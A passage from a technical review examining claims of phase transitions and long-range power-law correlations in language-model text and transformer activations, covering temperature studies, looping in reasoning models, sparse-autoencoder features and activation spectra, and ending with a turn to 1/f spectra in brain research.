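Nakaishi and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, in models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, and for eight other pairs of tags. The results were also similar when they replaced the tags with a series marking which characters are spaces. This answers the worry that a tagger can't handle nonsense, but the problems of limited length and differences between texts remain.

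### Other models and other temperatures

If the transition is real, it should appear at a similar temperature when measured in other ways. In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, to generate long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*. The study converts each word to a GloVe vector and distinguishes three states: periodic text at low temperatures, a critical state with power-law correlations, and an amorphous state in which correlations decay exponentially.

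Mikhaylovskiy reports that the periodic state ends at a temperature of about 0.8. The study tested temperatures 0.3 apart, including 0.7 and 1.0, so the change could lie anywhere between those two. At 0.7 and 1.0, correlations followed a power law for up to about 2,000 words, but when the fits to Qwen's text went up to 6,000 words, no temperature gave a clear power law. At a true critical point, the power law would have no such limit. With only ten texts per temperature, many of the curves were also very irregular.

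Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, studied newer and larger models, the Qwen3 family from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 texts of 300 tokens at each temperature and calculated a susceptibility much like χ, using the model's embedding vectors in place of tags. This susceptibility peaks near T = 1.4 for all model sizes, and the peak is higher for larger models. The estimated number of independent directions in which the texts vary is also lowest at temperatures between 1.3 and 1.5.

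Near the peak, Ruan and colleagues fitted the susceptibility with |T − T_c|^(−0.1), where T_c is the critical temperature. With such a small exponent, moving ten times closer to T_c raises the susceptibility by only 26%. In the standard two-dimensional magnet, where the exponent is −7/4, it would rise 56-fold. A divergence this weak is hard to distinguish from an ordinary rounded peak. They also report that the susceptibility converges as texts grow from 100 to 300 tokens, whereas at a critical point the peak should keep rising with length. The curves for different models and prompts don't collapse onto a single curve, so there is no sign yet of the universal behaviour that makes critical points useful in physics. Ruan and colleagues say the resemblance to a phase transition needs further investigation.

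Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, also used embedding vectors, but calculated an "energy" from the dot products between all pairs of tokens in a text. In texts of 1,024 tokens from Qwen2.5 models, the energy changes abruptly at about T = 1.2, whether the model has 0.5 or 32 billion parameters. Above that temperature, the energy stays high in models with at least 7 billion parameters and falls again in smaller ones.

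In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues measured how quickly the probabilities of whole outputs change with temperature. For one prompt and ten-token outputs from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the probabilities changed fastest at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. For many other prompts, the rate of change peaked near 1, far below 1, or at both. According to Kühn and Rosenow's summary of his 2023 work on GPT-2, Sebastián Bahamondes found that deterministic behaviour set in at a temperature of about 0.1.

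| Study | Models | What changes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia 70M, one prompt | Probabilities of ten-token outputs | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Bahamondes | GPT-2 | Correlations of tokens and embeddings | 0.1 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-Mini | Periodicity of word vectors | 0.8 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Integrated correlation of tags | 1 |
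| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | Energy of embeddings | 1.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Susceptibility of embeddings | 1.4 |

### Why the temperatures differ

The lowest temperatures in the table probably mark the point where sampling stops being deterministic. Suppose the most likely token is 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up at T = 1. At T = 0.02 the ratio is 117, so the model almost always picks the same token. At T = 0.1 it is 2.6, and the runner-up is picked more than a quarter of the time that either token is. This change occurs at each token separately and doesn't depend on correlations across the text.

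Mikhaylovskiy's value of 0.8 is the temperature at which the text stops looping, while the changes in the embedding measures at 1.2 and 1.4 seem to reflect mainly the start of nonsense. Nonsense can set in quite suddenly without any collective effect, because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 1%, and one suitable token has the other 99%. The unsuitable tokens' share rises to 13% at T = 1.2 and 50% at T = 1.4. Arnold and colleagues saw this kind of change in a control that drew each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. They conclude that the higher-temperature change in their experiment is perhaps better described as a crossover (a smooth change over a limited range) than as a phase transition.

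The temperature scale also varies between models. If a developer multiplied all of a model's output scores by 1.4, the model would behave at T = 1.4 as it used to at T = 1. Instruction tuning tends to make text more predictable, which may have a similar effect. So the spread in the table doesn't rule out a transition in each model, but the studies can't all be counted as confirming the same transition.

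### A grammar with no special temperature

Text from a trained model reflects the model's training and architecture as well as the statistics of language. Kühn and Rosenow removed the effects of training and architecture by using an artificial grammar whose next-token probabilities they could calculate exactly. The grammar has 16 symbols and a binary tree with ten levels, which gives texts of 1,024 tokens. At each node, a symbol produces a pair of symbols according to fixed random probabilities. To generate text at temperature T, they raised each exact next-token probability to the power 1/T, rescaled the results to sum to 1, and drew a token.

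They then measured the mutual information between the last token and earlier ones in 20 million texts per temperature. As the temperature rose, the mutual information shrank and fell off more steeply with distance, but the change was smooth. The curves had no plateau at low temperature and no clear exponential decay at high temperature. Several other versions of the grammar gave the same result, including one that forbade most combinations of symbols.

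The evidence for power-law decay is uneven across temperatures. From T = 1 upwards, the power-law fit had about a tenth of the exponential fit's error, but at the lowest temperatures it had about 80%. At high temperatures, the information fell to the noise level so quickly that as few as three averaged points remained for a fit. This makes it hard to rule out exponential decay.

A simplified version that can be solved on paper supports the result. It has two symbols, +1 and −1, and each child tends to match its parent. This is the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, placed on a tree. The correlation along one branch is

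q = tanh(J / 2T_B),

where J is the strength of the tendency to match and T_B is the magnet's temperature. As in Lin and Tegmark's tree, the correlation between tokens falls as a power law with γ = −2 log₂ q, so the exponent of the mutual information is −4 log₂ q. With J = 1, this is 0.08 at T_B = 0.2, 1.6 at 0.5 and 4.5 at 1. Temperature changes the exponent, but the decay remains a power law at every temperature above zero.

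This model has no plateau at low temperature because, unlike an ordinary magnet, it has no cold phase in which most spins align. The tokens are the leaves of a binary tree, and about half of the tree's nodes are leaves. Each leaf is attached by a single branch, and disorder among so many loosely attached spins prevents overall alignment at any temperature above zero.

The tree also shows a weakness in using the integrated correlation as a test. For J = 1, γ passes 1 at T_B = 0.57. Below that temperature χ grows without limit, and above it χ levels off. Nakaishi and colleagues found the same contrast, but in the tree the correlations follow a power law on both sides of T_B. A change from growing to levelling off therefore doesn't prove that power laws are confined to one temperature. GPT-2's power-law-like curve at T = 1.7 would be consistent with this, although the loops at low temperature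 would not.

Kühn and Rosenow don't claim to have ruled out a transition in real models. The sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, while T_B acts on the whole tree at once, so the magnet only illustrates the result. Their grammar uses a fixed, balanced tree, which real sentences don't follow. It also involves no training, so it leaves out any loops caused by a model's mistakes. The 1,024-token texts are no longer than those in the Pythia experiments. Mutual information between pairs of tokens can also miss structure that involves many tokens at once.

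A richer grammar can have a phase transition. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) simulated a grammar in which symbols split into identical copies and can change depending on their two neighbours. With 20 symbols and texts of up to 4,096 symbols, the correlation decayed as a power law below a temperature of about 0.24 and rapidly above it. Distant symbols can be correlated because they, or the symbols they came from, were neighbours when the text was shorter. A language model adds tokens only at the end, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly. The grammar's temperature also controls how strongly neighbours influence a symbol, and isn't a sampling temperature.

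In this grammar, power laws appear throughout the low-temperature phase, as in a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition. So finding a power law at one temperature doesn't show that this temperature is the critical point, even in a system that has a transition.

### Whether human language is critical

Nakaishi and colleagues claim that natural language is itself critical, based partly on perplexity, the exponential of a model's mean surprisal on existing text. They calculated perplexity on 200 texts from the Pile for models at different temperatures and stages of training, and it was lowest for the fully trained model at T = 1, close to the critical point.

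Surprisal would be lowest at T = 1 even without a critical point, because training minimises it at that temperature. If a fully trained model predicted its training text better at T = 0.9, training could have achieved the same improvement by multiplying the model's output scores by 1/0.9. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time and a model has learned that probability, its average surprisal is 0.72 bits per toss at T = 1, 0.89 bits at T = 0.5 and 0.78 bits at T = 2. The minimum is at T = 1 even though the tosses are independent and there is no phase transition. Arnold and colleagues likewise note that models approximate the distribution of their training data at T = 1 by construction.

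Nakaishi and colleagues also compared the Pile with Pythia's text. In the Pile, the correlation between proper nouns is close to τ^(−0.2), and the integrated correlation grows about as fast as in Pythia's text near T = 1. This confirms that Pythia imitates its training data well at T = 1, as a good model should. It doesn't show that the data are critical, because criticality depends on how the statistics change with temperature, and human text has no temperature to vary.

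Training doesn't guarantee that the transition lies at T = 1. The measurements aren't precise enough to establish that loops end and nonsense begins at exactly that temperature in every accurate pretrained model, though this would be a striking fact about language if true. For GPT-2, χ peaks at about 1.1 and clearly levels off only by 1.5. Mikhaylovskiy's interval for the end of loops runs from 0.7 to 1.0, and Sun and Haghighat's energy changes at 1.2. These results are also compatible with loops ending somewhat below T = 1 and nonsense starting somewhat above it, with ordinary text over a broad range in between.

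### Finite texts and loops in newer models

Strictly speaking, a transformer with a fixed context window cannot have a temperature-driven phase transition. At any temperature above zero, the correlations in its text must eventually decay exponentially, as with the LSTM that saw only 128 characters. A phase transition can exist only in an idealised limit where the window grows with the text.

For loops, this limit would require the chance of leaving to keep falling with each repetition. If the chance stays the same, the number of surviving loops falls exponentially. If it falls as c/n after n repetitions, the number of survivors falls as the power law n^(−c). If it falls as 1/n², some loops never end, and the correlation levels off above zero. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models become more confident in continuing a repetition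 the longer it lasts, so the chance of leaving does fall. But once the loop fills the context window, further repetitions can't change the model's input, and the chance stops falling.

Loops in short experiments can also look permanent when they aren't. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a loop at each token, about 90% of loops last at least 1,024 tokens, but hardly any last 100,000.

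Many current models rarely repeat themselves even well below T = 1, which seems to contradict a repetitive phase there. Nakaishi and colleagues reply that text away from the critical point should still look natural up to some length, and that its phase becomes clear only in longer text. They think that for models with large context windows and other refinements, this length probably exceeds what practical tasks require. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test unless someone can predict the length for a given model and temperature. It also means that the repetitive phase may matter little in practice for such models.

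Some open reasoning models still loop at low temperature. Pipis and colleagues tested these models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, one with 32 billion looped in 37%, and QwQ-32B, another 32-billion-parameter model, looped in only 4%. Several instruction-tuned models without long reasoning looped very little. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

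A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on QwQ-32B's responses looped in 30% of its own. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Suppose the right next step has a probability of 70% in the training data and restating an earlier fact has 30%. A model that can't distinguish the right step from four others gives each of the five 14%, which makes restating the most likely single choice. The probability of restating rises from 30% at T = 1 to 48% at T = 0.5 and 81% at T = 0.25, and a model that keeps making this choice gets stuck in a loop.

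On this account, the temperature at which loops appear depends on the model and the task. The smaller model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. This is hard to reconcile with a single critical temperature set by language itself. Raising the temperature removes most of the loops but not the errors that cause them, and the smaller model still wrote longer responses than its teacher.

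## Correlations inside transformer activations

The experiments on temperature and loops deal only with the tokens a model generates. The most detailed study of correlations in a model's activations is by Cagnetta and Acevedo, who attribute these correlations to latent variables that the model keeps encoding over many tokens.

Their measure is the layer autocorrelation c(τ) defined earlier, the average dot product of two standardised activations τ tokens apart, one of which always belongs to the last token the model reads. For example, suppose two activations each have length 1, with 30% of each one's squared length along a shared "whaling" direction. If the remaining parts of the two vectors are perpendicular to each other, their dot product is 0.3. Summing c(τ) over all lags gives one number per layer, the integrated autocorrelation.

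### A language with known latent variables

Nobody has a full list of the latent variables in real text, so Cagnetta and Acevedo began with an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. Like Lin and Tegmark's example, it generates sentences with a binary tree. A root symbol produces a pair of symbols, each of those produces another pair, and after five rounds the bottom row has 32 tokens. There are 32 different symbols, and each can produce any of eight pairs. No pair has two possible parents, so the tokens determine the whole tree. A five-layer transformer trained on 268 million of these sentences reached almost the lowest possible prediction error.

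Each symbol above the bottom row of the tree is a latent variable that governs a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. To find out which variables the activations encode, Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted each one as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree. In layer 1, activations at even positions mostly encode the pair that has just ended, and in layer 2, those at every fourth position mostly encode the block of four that has just ended. In layer 3, the variable for the first block of eight accounts for 83% of the variance at position 8. Its share falls to 71% at position 9, 42% at position 10 and 7–14% at positions 12 to 15. At position 16, where the block of 16 ends, the activation no longer encodes the variable.

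So the model tends to keep the variable for a finished block until the larger block around it is also finished. This predicts the shape of the autocorrelation curve. After 31 tokens, the last activation should still encode three finished blocks:

| Block | Position where the model first encodes it | Lags at which an earlier activation shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 29–30 | 30 | 1 |
| Tokens 25–28 | 28 | 1 to 3 |
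| Tokens 17–24 | 24 | 1 to 7 |

The curve should therefore look like a staircase, with drops after lags 1, 3 and 7. In layer 4, the curve falls sevenfold between lags 3 and 4 and 13-fold between lags 7 and 8. Each deeper variable adds a longer plateau. The variable for tokens 1 to 16 could have extended the staircase to lag 15, but the last activation hardly encodes it.

The predicted codes, including those for variables whose blocks haven't ended yet, account for 55–95% of the layer-4 curve, depending on the lag. The three finished blocks in the table contribute 74–83% at lags 4 to 7, the longest plateau, but only 32–52% at lags 1 to 3. Much of the rest at lags 1 to 3 comes from combinations of variables that a simple sum can't represent.

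The experiment is less informative about exponents. The correlation between tokens in this language typically shrinks about eightfold with each level of the tree, or each time the lag doubles, which corresponds to γ = 3. This power law is far too steep to count as long-range. The drops in layer 4 are about as large. Correlations are much stronger in deep layers than between tokens, but there is no sign that their exponent is smaller, and a staircase with three steps is too short for fitting an exponent. The results also come from a single grammar and a single training run.

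### The staircase during training

The model's prediction error falls in stages as it learns about larger and larger blocks. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of layer 4 at one checkpoint in each stage:

| Largest block the model has learned | Lags that stand out in layer 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 |
| 8 tokens | 1 to 3 |
| 16 tokens | 1 to 7 |
| 32 tokens | 1 to 7, now at their final height |

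The plateaus appear one at a time, which is good evidence that they come from the latent variables. But the plateau for a block of four appears only when the model has learned blocks of eight, and the plateau for a block of eight only when it has learned blocks of 16. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest, but haven't tested, that the model starts carrying a variable forward once it is learning the larger block that contains it.

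Before training, the autocorrelation is positive and doesn't decay with lag. It rises from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. This happens because an untrained network's attention is nearly uniform, so each layer adds an average of the preceding context to every activation, and two activations in the same text share much of that context. Training removes this flat component from the synthetic model, but the untrained model shows that a transformer can have correlations that span the whole text and increase with depth without having learned anything. In a pretrained model, such an increase is therefore weak evidence that deeper layers encode more abstract variables.

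### Five pretrained models

Cagnetta and Acevedo then studied Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M on text from Wikipedia and the Pile. In all five models, the autocorrelation at a given lag increases with depth, although the curves for Pythia cross in places. In the first layers, the autocorrelation disappears within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it falls and then levels off at a positive value for the rest of the sample.

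A constant offset in each document would produce a flat tail like this. To check this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the activations across token positions within each sample, which preserves the sample's average activation but removes the order. The curves became flat, at a height that still increased with depth. Subtracting each sample's average activation removed the tail.

With the offset removed, the integrated autocorrelation increases through the first half of the network and then stays roughly level or declines slightly. The further increase in the deepest layers, seen only when the offset is included, therefore comes from information shared by the whole sample and not from the order of its tokens. This information, such as the document's topic or language, may well be useful to the model, but it produces a constant offset rather than a power law.

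As with surprisal, subtracting the average also removes some real correlation. In a sample of 200 tokens, a true autocorrelation of τ^(−0.5) would appear to reach zero at about lag 50. Samples of this length are too short to reliably separate a document-wide offset from a long-range correlation. Cagnetta and Acevedo don't fit an exponent for any of the pretrained models.

### How long features stay active

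Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders to connect the curves to latent variables in real text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, often tens of thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning. A feature is active at a token if its weight there isn't zero, and its persistence is the number of consecutive tokens at which it stays active.

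Average persistence increases with depth in all five models, mostly in the first half of the network. For the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, it rises from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens. Features that are active more often also have longer runs by chance, but this effect is small. With the positions within each sample shuffled, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens.

Layers with more persistent features also have a larger integrated autocorrelation. The correlation coefficient across layers is between 0.50 and 0.96, depending on the model, the text, the type of average and whether the offset is removed. This is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, since any two quantities that increase with depth will be correlated across layers. Better evidence is that, except in Gemma 2 9B, removing the offset mostly strengthens the relationship, because the autocorrelation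 then levels off in the later layers, much as persistence does.

Runs of 1.8 tokens can't explain a correlation at lag 50 on their own. Some features stay active for tens of tokens, but fewer than 1% in any layer average more than 25. Long correlations more likely come from features that recur. For example, a whaling feature could be active at "whale", "harpoon" and "ship" but not at the words in between. Its runs would be short, but it would still make distant activations similar throughout a chapter.

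The autoencoders may also break up continuous runs. For a typical feature, 5–11% of runs are followed by exactly one inactive token and then another run. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) gives a more general reason. The training objective of a sparse autoencoder treats token activations as independent and allows for about the same number of active features at every token. If an activation needs more features than that, the autoencoder can assign different sets of features to two very similar activations. A slowly changing latent variable could then show up as a series of short-lived features, so the measured persistence may well be too low.

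### Removing features

Cagnetta and Acevedo also calculated how much of the autocorrelation disappears when they remove a persistent feature. They used the deepest layer with an available autoencoder and selected 500 of the longest runs. At every token of a run except the last, they subtracted the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction. They then recomputed the average dot product with the activation at the last token. These are the reductions on text from the Pile:

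| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | One non-persistent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% |

With the Wikipedia text included, removing one persistent feature lowers the autocorrelation by 3–13%, while removing a non-persistent one lowers it by less than 1%. Persistent features also tend to be stronger, so the comparison isn't entirely even. In Gemma 2 9B, they typically accounted for 1.2% of an activation's squared length, compared with 0.29% for the non-persistent features. This fourfold difference explains some of the gap, but probably not all, since removing a non-persistent feature had almost no effect.

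The larger limitation is that the calculation edits recorded activations without feeding them back into the model. If two vectors share a component, removing it from one generally lowers their dot product. The result therefore measures how much of the correlation a feature accounts for, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Removing all active features still leaves about a third to over half of the correlation, partly because the autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

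The Pythia results show another weakness of the method. Removing a feature still lowered the correlation by 7–9% when the reference token came one to three tokens after the end of the run. The feature's direction apparently remains in Pythia's activations after the autoencoder stops detecting the feature.

### Concepts that last as long as their subject

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tracked individual concepts in Anthropic's Claude models without sparse autoencoders. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, ranks the words in the vocabulary by how much an activation raises the model's tendency to produce them, now or later in the text, based on an average over 1,000 prompts. They measured how often the same word stays at the top of the ranking across nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions.

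In the early layers, this happens about as often as chance would predict. It becomes much more common about a third of the way through the network, peaks in the middle layers and falls back towards chance in the final ones, where the activations mainly represent the next token. The last layer of the synthetic model also shifted towards next-token prediction, and its autocorrelation was about a tenth of layer 3's. The results for the early layers are less certain because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the lens may miss concepts that are present.

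Another experiment tested what makes a concept disappear. The model read lists of 80 words, in four blocks of 20, with each block drawn from a different category. Words from a category appeared near the top of the ranking at the start of its block, stayed there until the block ended, and disappeared within a few words of the change. How long a concept lasts therefore depends on when the subject changes, not on a fixed number of tokens.

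If the same is true in ordinary text, the activations would inherit the distribution of topic lengths. Topics of very different lengths can produce a power law in a book, and they could then also produce one in the model's activations as it reads the book. But the directions the lens identifies explain at most 10% more of the variance in activations than random directions do, so most of the layer autocorrelation could come from something else.

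### Correlations that depend on position

A decay exponent is easiest to interpret if the correlation depends only on the lag. But in two pretrained models processing text from the Pile, Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation at a fixed lag differed noticeably between positions in the sequence, while it was nearly the same at every position in a surrogate with constant statistics. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, also increased steadily with position.

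The activations are therefore not stationary, but the conversions between γ, β and H require stationarity. A single exponent for a layer is at best an average over positions. Cagnetta and Acevedo avoid mixing positions by always using the last token as the reference, but a larger lag then means a position nearer the start. Cagnetta and Acevedo disregard the drop in their curves at the longest lags because the first token of a sample has an unusual activation in these models.

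Lubana and colleagues also report that the previous 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of an activation. They calculate this by measuring how much of the activation lies in the space spanned by the previous ones. This differs from a correlation of 0.8, because 500 vectors can span up to 500 dimensions. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, 500 random vectors would capture about 25% of an unrelated random vector. They would probably capture more of a real activation, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The 80% figure is evidence of strong dependence on context only to the extent that it exceeds such a baseline, and it doesn't show how the dependence decays.

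### How far the influence of a word extends

Two activations can be correlated because both reflect the same topic, even if the earlier word has no effect on the later activation. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured the effect of a word on later activations directly. They replaced one word in a 600-word text with another plausible word and recorded how much each unit in the small version of GPT-2 changed at later positions. A unit's integration window is its average change as a function of the distance Δ from the replaced word.

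After comparing many possible formulas on separate test data, they found that a mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted best in every layer:

θ(Δ) ≈ c·(Δ+1)^(−a) + (1−c)·e^(−bΔ).

The power law's weight c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11, and its exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. At a distance of 100, the power-law term therefore retains about 0.9% of its initial value in layer 3 and 9% in layer 12. The shift to a power law is only partial, because the exponential is still the larger term at very short distances in the last layers. But the power law decays so slowly that it accounts for about 20 times as much of the total influence in the last layer.

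Skrill and Norman-Haignere found similar trends in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions. In an untrained model, every earlier word had about the same influence. This result matches the flat autocorrelation of the untrained synthetic model and shows that the decay comes from training.

A word's influence depends on sentence boundaries as well as distance. In a second experiment, the texts consisted of five 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. In the later layers, the influence of a word dropped at the end of its sentence. Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, report a similar pattern in models' predictions. They compared a prediction based only on nearby words with one based on the full context. The difference shrank as a power law of the number of nearby words included, and dropped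 sharply at the sentence boundary.

These power laws describe how a model uses its context, and nobody has established how they relate to the autocorrelation of activations. In a physical system at equilibrium, correlations determine how the system responds to a small disturbance. A transformer isn't such a system, so this may not be true of it. Cagnetta and Acevedo propose testing whether layers with longer-range correlations also carry disturbances farther.

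### Power spectra along a text

The power spectrum can also show slow changes. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fourier Transformer*, treated each component of RoBERTa's activations as a series along the text, calculated its spectrum, and averaged the spectra over all components and many Wikipedia texts. The spectrum of the word embeddings was fairly flat, with some spikes at low frequencies. In deeper layers, more of the power was at low frequencies and the spikes became smoother.

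Neighbouring activations in deep layers are partly redundant, and He et al. used this redundancy to speed up transformers by discarding the highest frequencies. After fine-tuning, BART still performed fairly well when they discarded up to 70% of the frequency components.

A shift to low frequencies is consistent with the growing autocorrelation in the other experiments, but short memory can also cause it. The short-memory series with coefficient 0.8 from the section on measurement has 81 times as much power at the lowest frequencies as at the highest. He and colleagues didn't fit an exponent at the lowest frequencies, where short and long memory would differ.

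### The five-thirds exponent

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied these spectra in *Turbulence-like 5/3 spectral scaling in contextual representations of language*. They used three versions of BERT for Chinese, German and Japanese texts, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, for English ones. People wrote some of the texts, and the model DeepSeek-V3 generated the others. The researchers cut every text to 1,200 tokens, took the final layer's activations and calculated the change from each token to the next.

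The power spectrum of these changes rose with frequency as a power law with an exponent close to 5/3, in all four languages and for both kinds of text. More than 90% of the components had exponents within 10% of that value. The pattern disappeared when Yang and colleagues used fixed word vectors, which ignore context, or shuffled the activations. They compare it to turbulence, where large eddies break up into smaller ones. According to Kolmogorov's law, the power of the velocity fluctuations in turbulence falls with frequency as f^(−5/3).

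The comparison doesn't hold, because the two exponents have opposite signs and describe different kinds of signal. Kolmogorov's exponent describes the velocity itself, whereas the +5/3 describes differences between successive activations. Differencing adds 2 to the slope of a spectrum at low frequencies. Undoing it, a step that Yang and colleagues don't take, gives

S(f) ∝ f^(5/3 − 2) = f^(−1/3),

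so β is about 0.33 and H about 0.67. Waves ten times as long have about 2.2 times the power in the activations and 46 times the power in turbulence. The mismatch remains if one differences the turbulent velocity instead, since its spectrum would then have a slope of +1/3. The result is also far from 1/f noise, which would give a slope of +1 after differencing.

Since differenced white noise has a slope of +2, the evidence for any slow correlation is the gap between 2 and 5/3. Shuffling the activations before differencing should bring the slope close to 2. The shuffled control therefore confirms that their order matters, but the steep rise comes mostly from the differencing.

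The same conversion applies to the approximate slopes that Yang and colleagues report for other layers:

| Activations | Slope of the differences | β | H | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers, all four models | +1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| German and Japanese BERT, layers 6 to 9 | +1.85 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Chinese BERT, around layer 7 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS, layers 7 to 19 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

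In GPT-OSS, as in the Claude models, activations are more persistent in the middle layers than in the final ones. In German and Japanese BERT, they are most persistent in the final layers. Because the exponent varies between layers of the same model, 5/3 is not a general property of transformer activations, although the final layers of these four models have exponents close to it.

An H of 0.67 is close to the 0.70 that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found for surprisal and the 0.69 to 0.75 for word ranks in Shakespeare, Dickens and Darwin. This could mean that activations follow the long-range correlations of the text, but the fit covers only about one decade of frequencies, or periods of roughly 10 to 100 tokens, which is too short to tell. A short-memory series with coefficient 0.57, which loses 99% of its correlation within nine tokens, has the same ratio of power between the two ends of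 that range as the fitted power law. Its spectrum would curve visibly on logarithmic axes, but a sum of several short-memory series could come much closer to a straight line.

### Power laws and slow decay

Few of these studies test for a power law, and those that do measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Range | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and Acevedo, synthetic language | Layer autocorrelation | Up to 30 tokens | Staircase with three steps |
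| Cagnetta and Acevedo, pretrained models | Layer autocorrelation | Whole sample | Slow decay to a constant level |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Persistence of the top-ranked word | Nearby positions | Persistence, no fitted curve |
| Lubana and colleagues | Dependence on previous activations | Up to 500 tokens | Strong dependence that varies with position |
| Skrill and Norman-Haignere | Influence of a replaced word | Texts of 600 words | Power law plus exponential |
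| He and colleagues | Power spectrum of activations | Not fitted | Shift to low frequencies |
| Yang and colleagues | Power spectrum of differences | Waves of 10 to 100 tokens | Power law over about one decade |

Among these studies, only Yang and colleagues fitted an exponent to the correlations of real models' activations. Others have published DFA slopes for GPT-2 and LSTM activations as part of comparisons with the brain. Long-range correlations in books extend over thousands of words, far beyond the range of Yang and colleagues' fit. To find out whether activations share them, researchers could measure c(τ) in documents of 10,000 tokens or more and compare each layer with layer 0, which reflects the text alone. If the exponent were the same in every layer, the correlations would come from the text. A smaller exponent in deeper layers would mean that the model's processing made them decay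 more slowly.

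## What 1/f spectra and avalanches mean in brain research

Comparisons between language models and the brain use four statistics from neuroscience: the slope of the power spectrum, the DFA exponent, avalanches and metastability. Neuroscientists use them to tell wakefulness from deep sleep and anaesthesia. Many also read them as signs that the brain works near a critical point, but that claim is much harder to establish.

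### The slope of the power spectrum

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. To estimate the spectrum, researchers usually cut the recording into overlapping windows and average their spectra. *Sleep Deprivation in Mice*, which used electrodes inside the skull, used four-second windows that overlapped by half. Rhythms such as the 10 Hz alpha wave appear as peaks on a sloping background. The program FOOOF ("fitting oscillations and one over f") fits the peaks and the background separately, and the steepness of the background is the spectral exponent β.

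According to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, the exponent between 1 and 40 Hz rises in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep, and when the anaesthetic propofol makes people unconscious. The states rank differently at other frequencies. *Dynamics of high frequency brain activity* (Moffett, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) reports that the exponent between 200 and 2,000 Hz in rats was 1.99 in wakefulness, 2.58 in non-REM sleep and 3.08 in REM sleep. By that measure, REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, is further from wakefulness than deep sleep.

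One proposed explanation is that a steeper slope reflects more inhibition relative to excitation. Inhibitory currents in the cortex typically last longer than excitatory ones. A current that decays exponentially with time constant t has a spectrum that is flat up to about 1/(2πt) and falls above that frequency. If excitatory currents last 2 ms and inhibitory ones 10 ms, their spectra start to fall at about 80 Hz and 16 Hz. More inhibition then adds power mainly at low frequencies, which steepens the slope between 16 and 80 Hz. Propofol is thought to strengthen inhibition, so its effect on the slope fits this explanation. But propofol also changes the slow waves of 1 to 4 Hz, which lie inside the fitted range and may affect the slope too.

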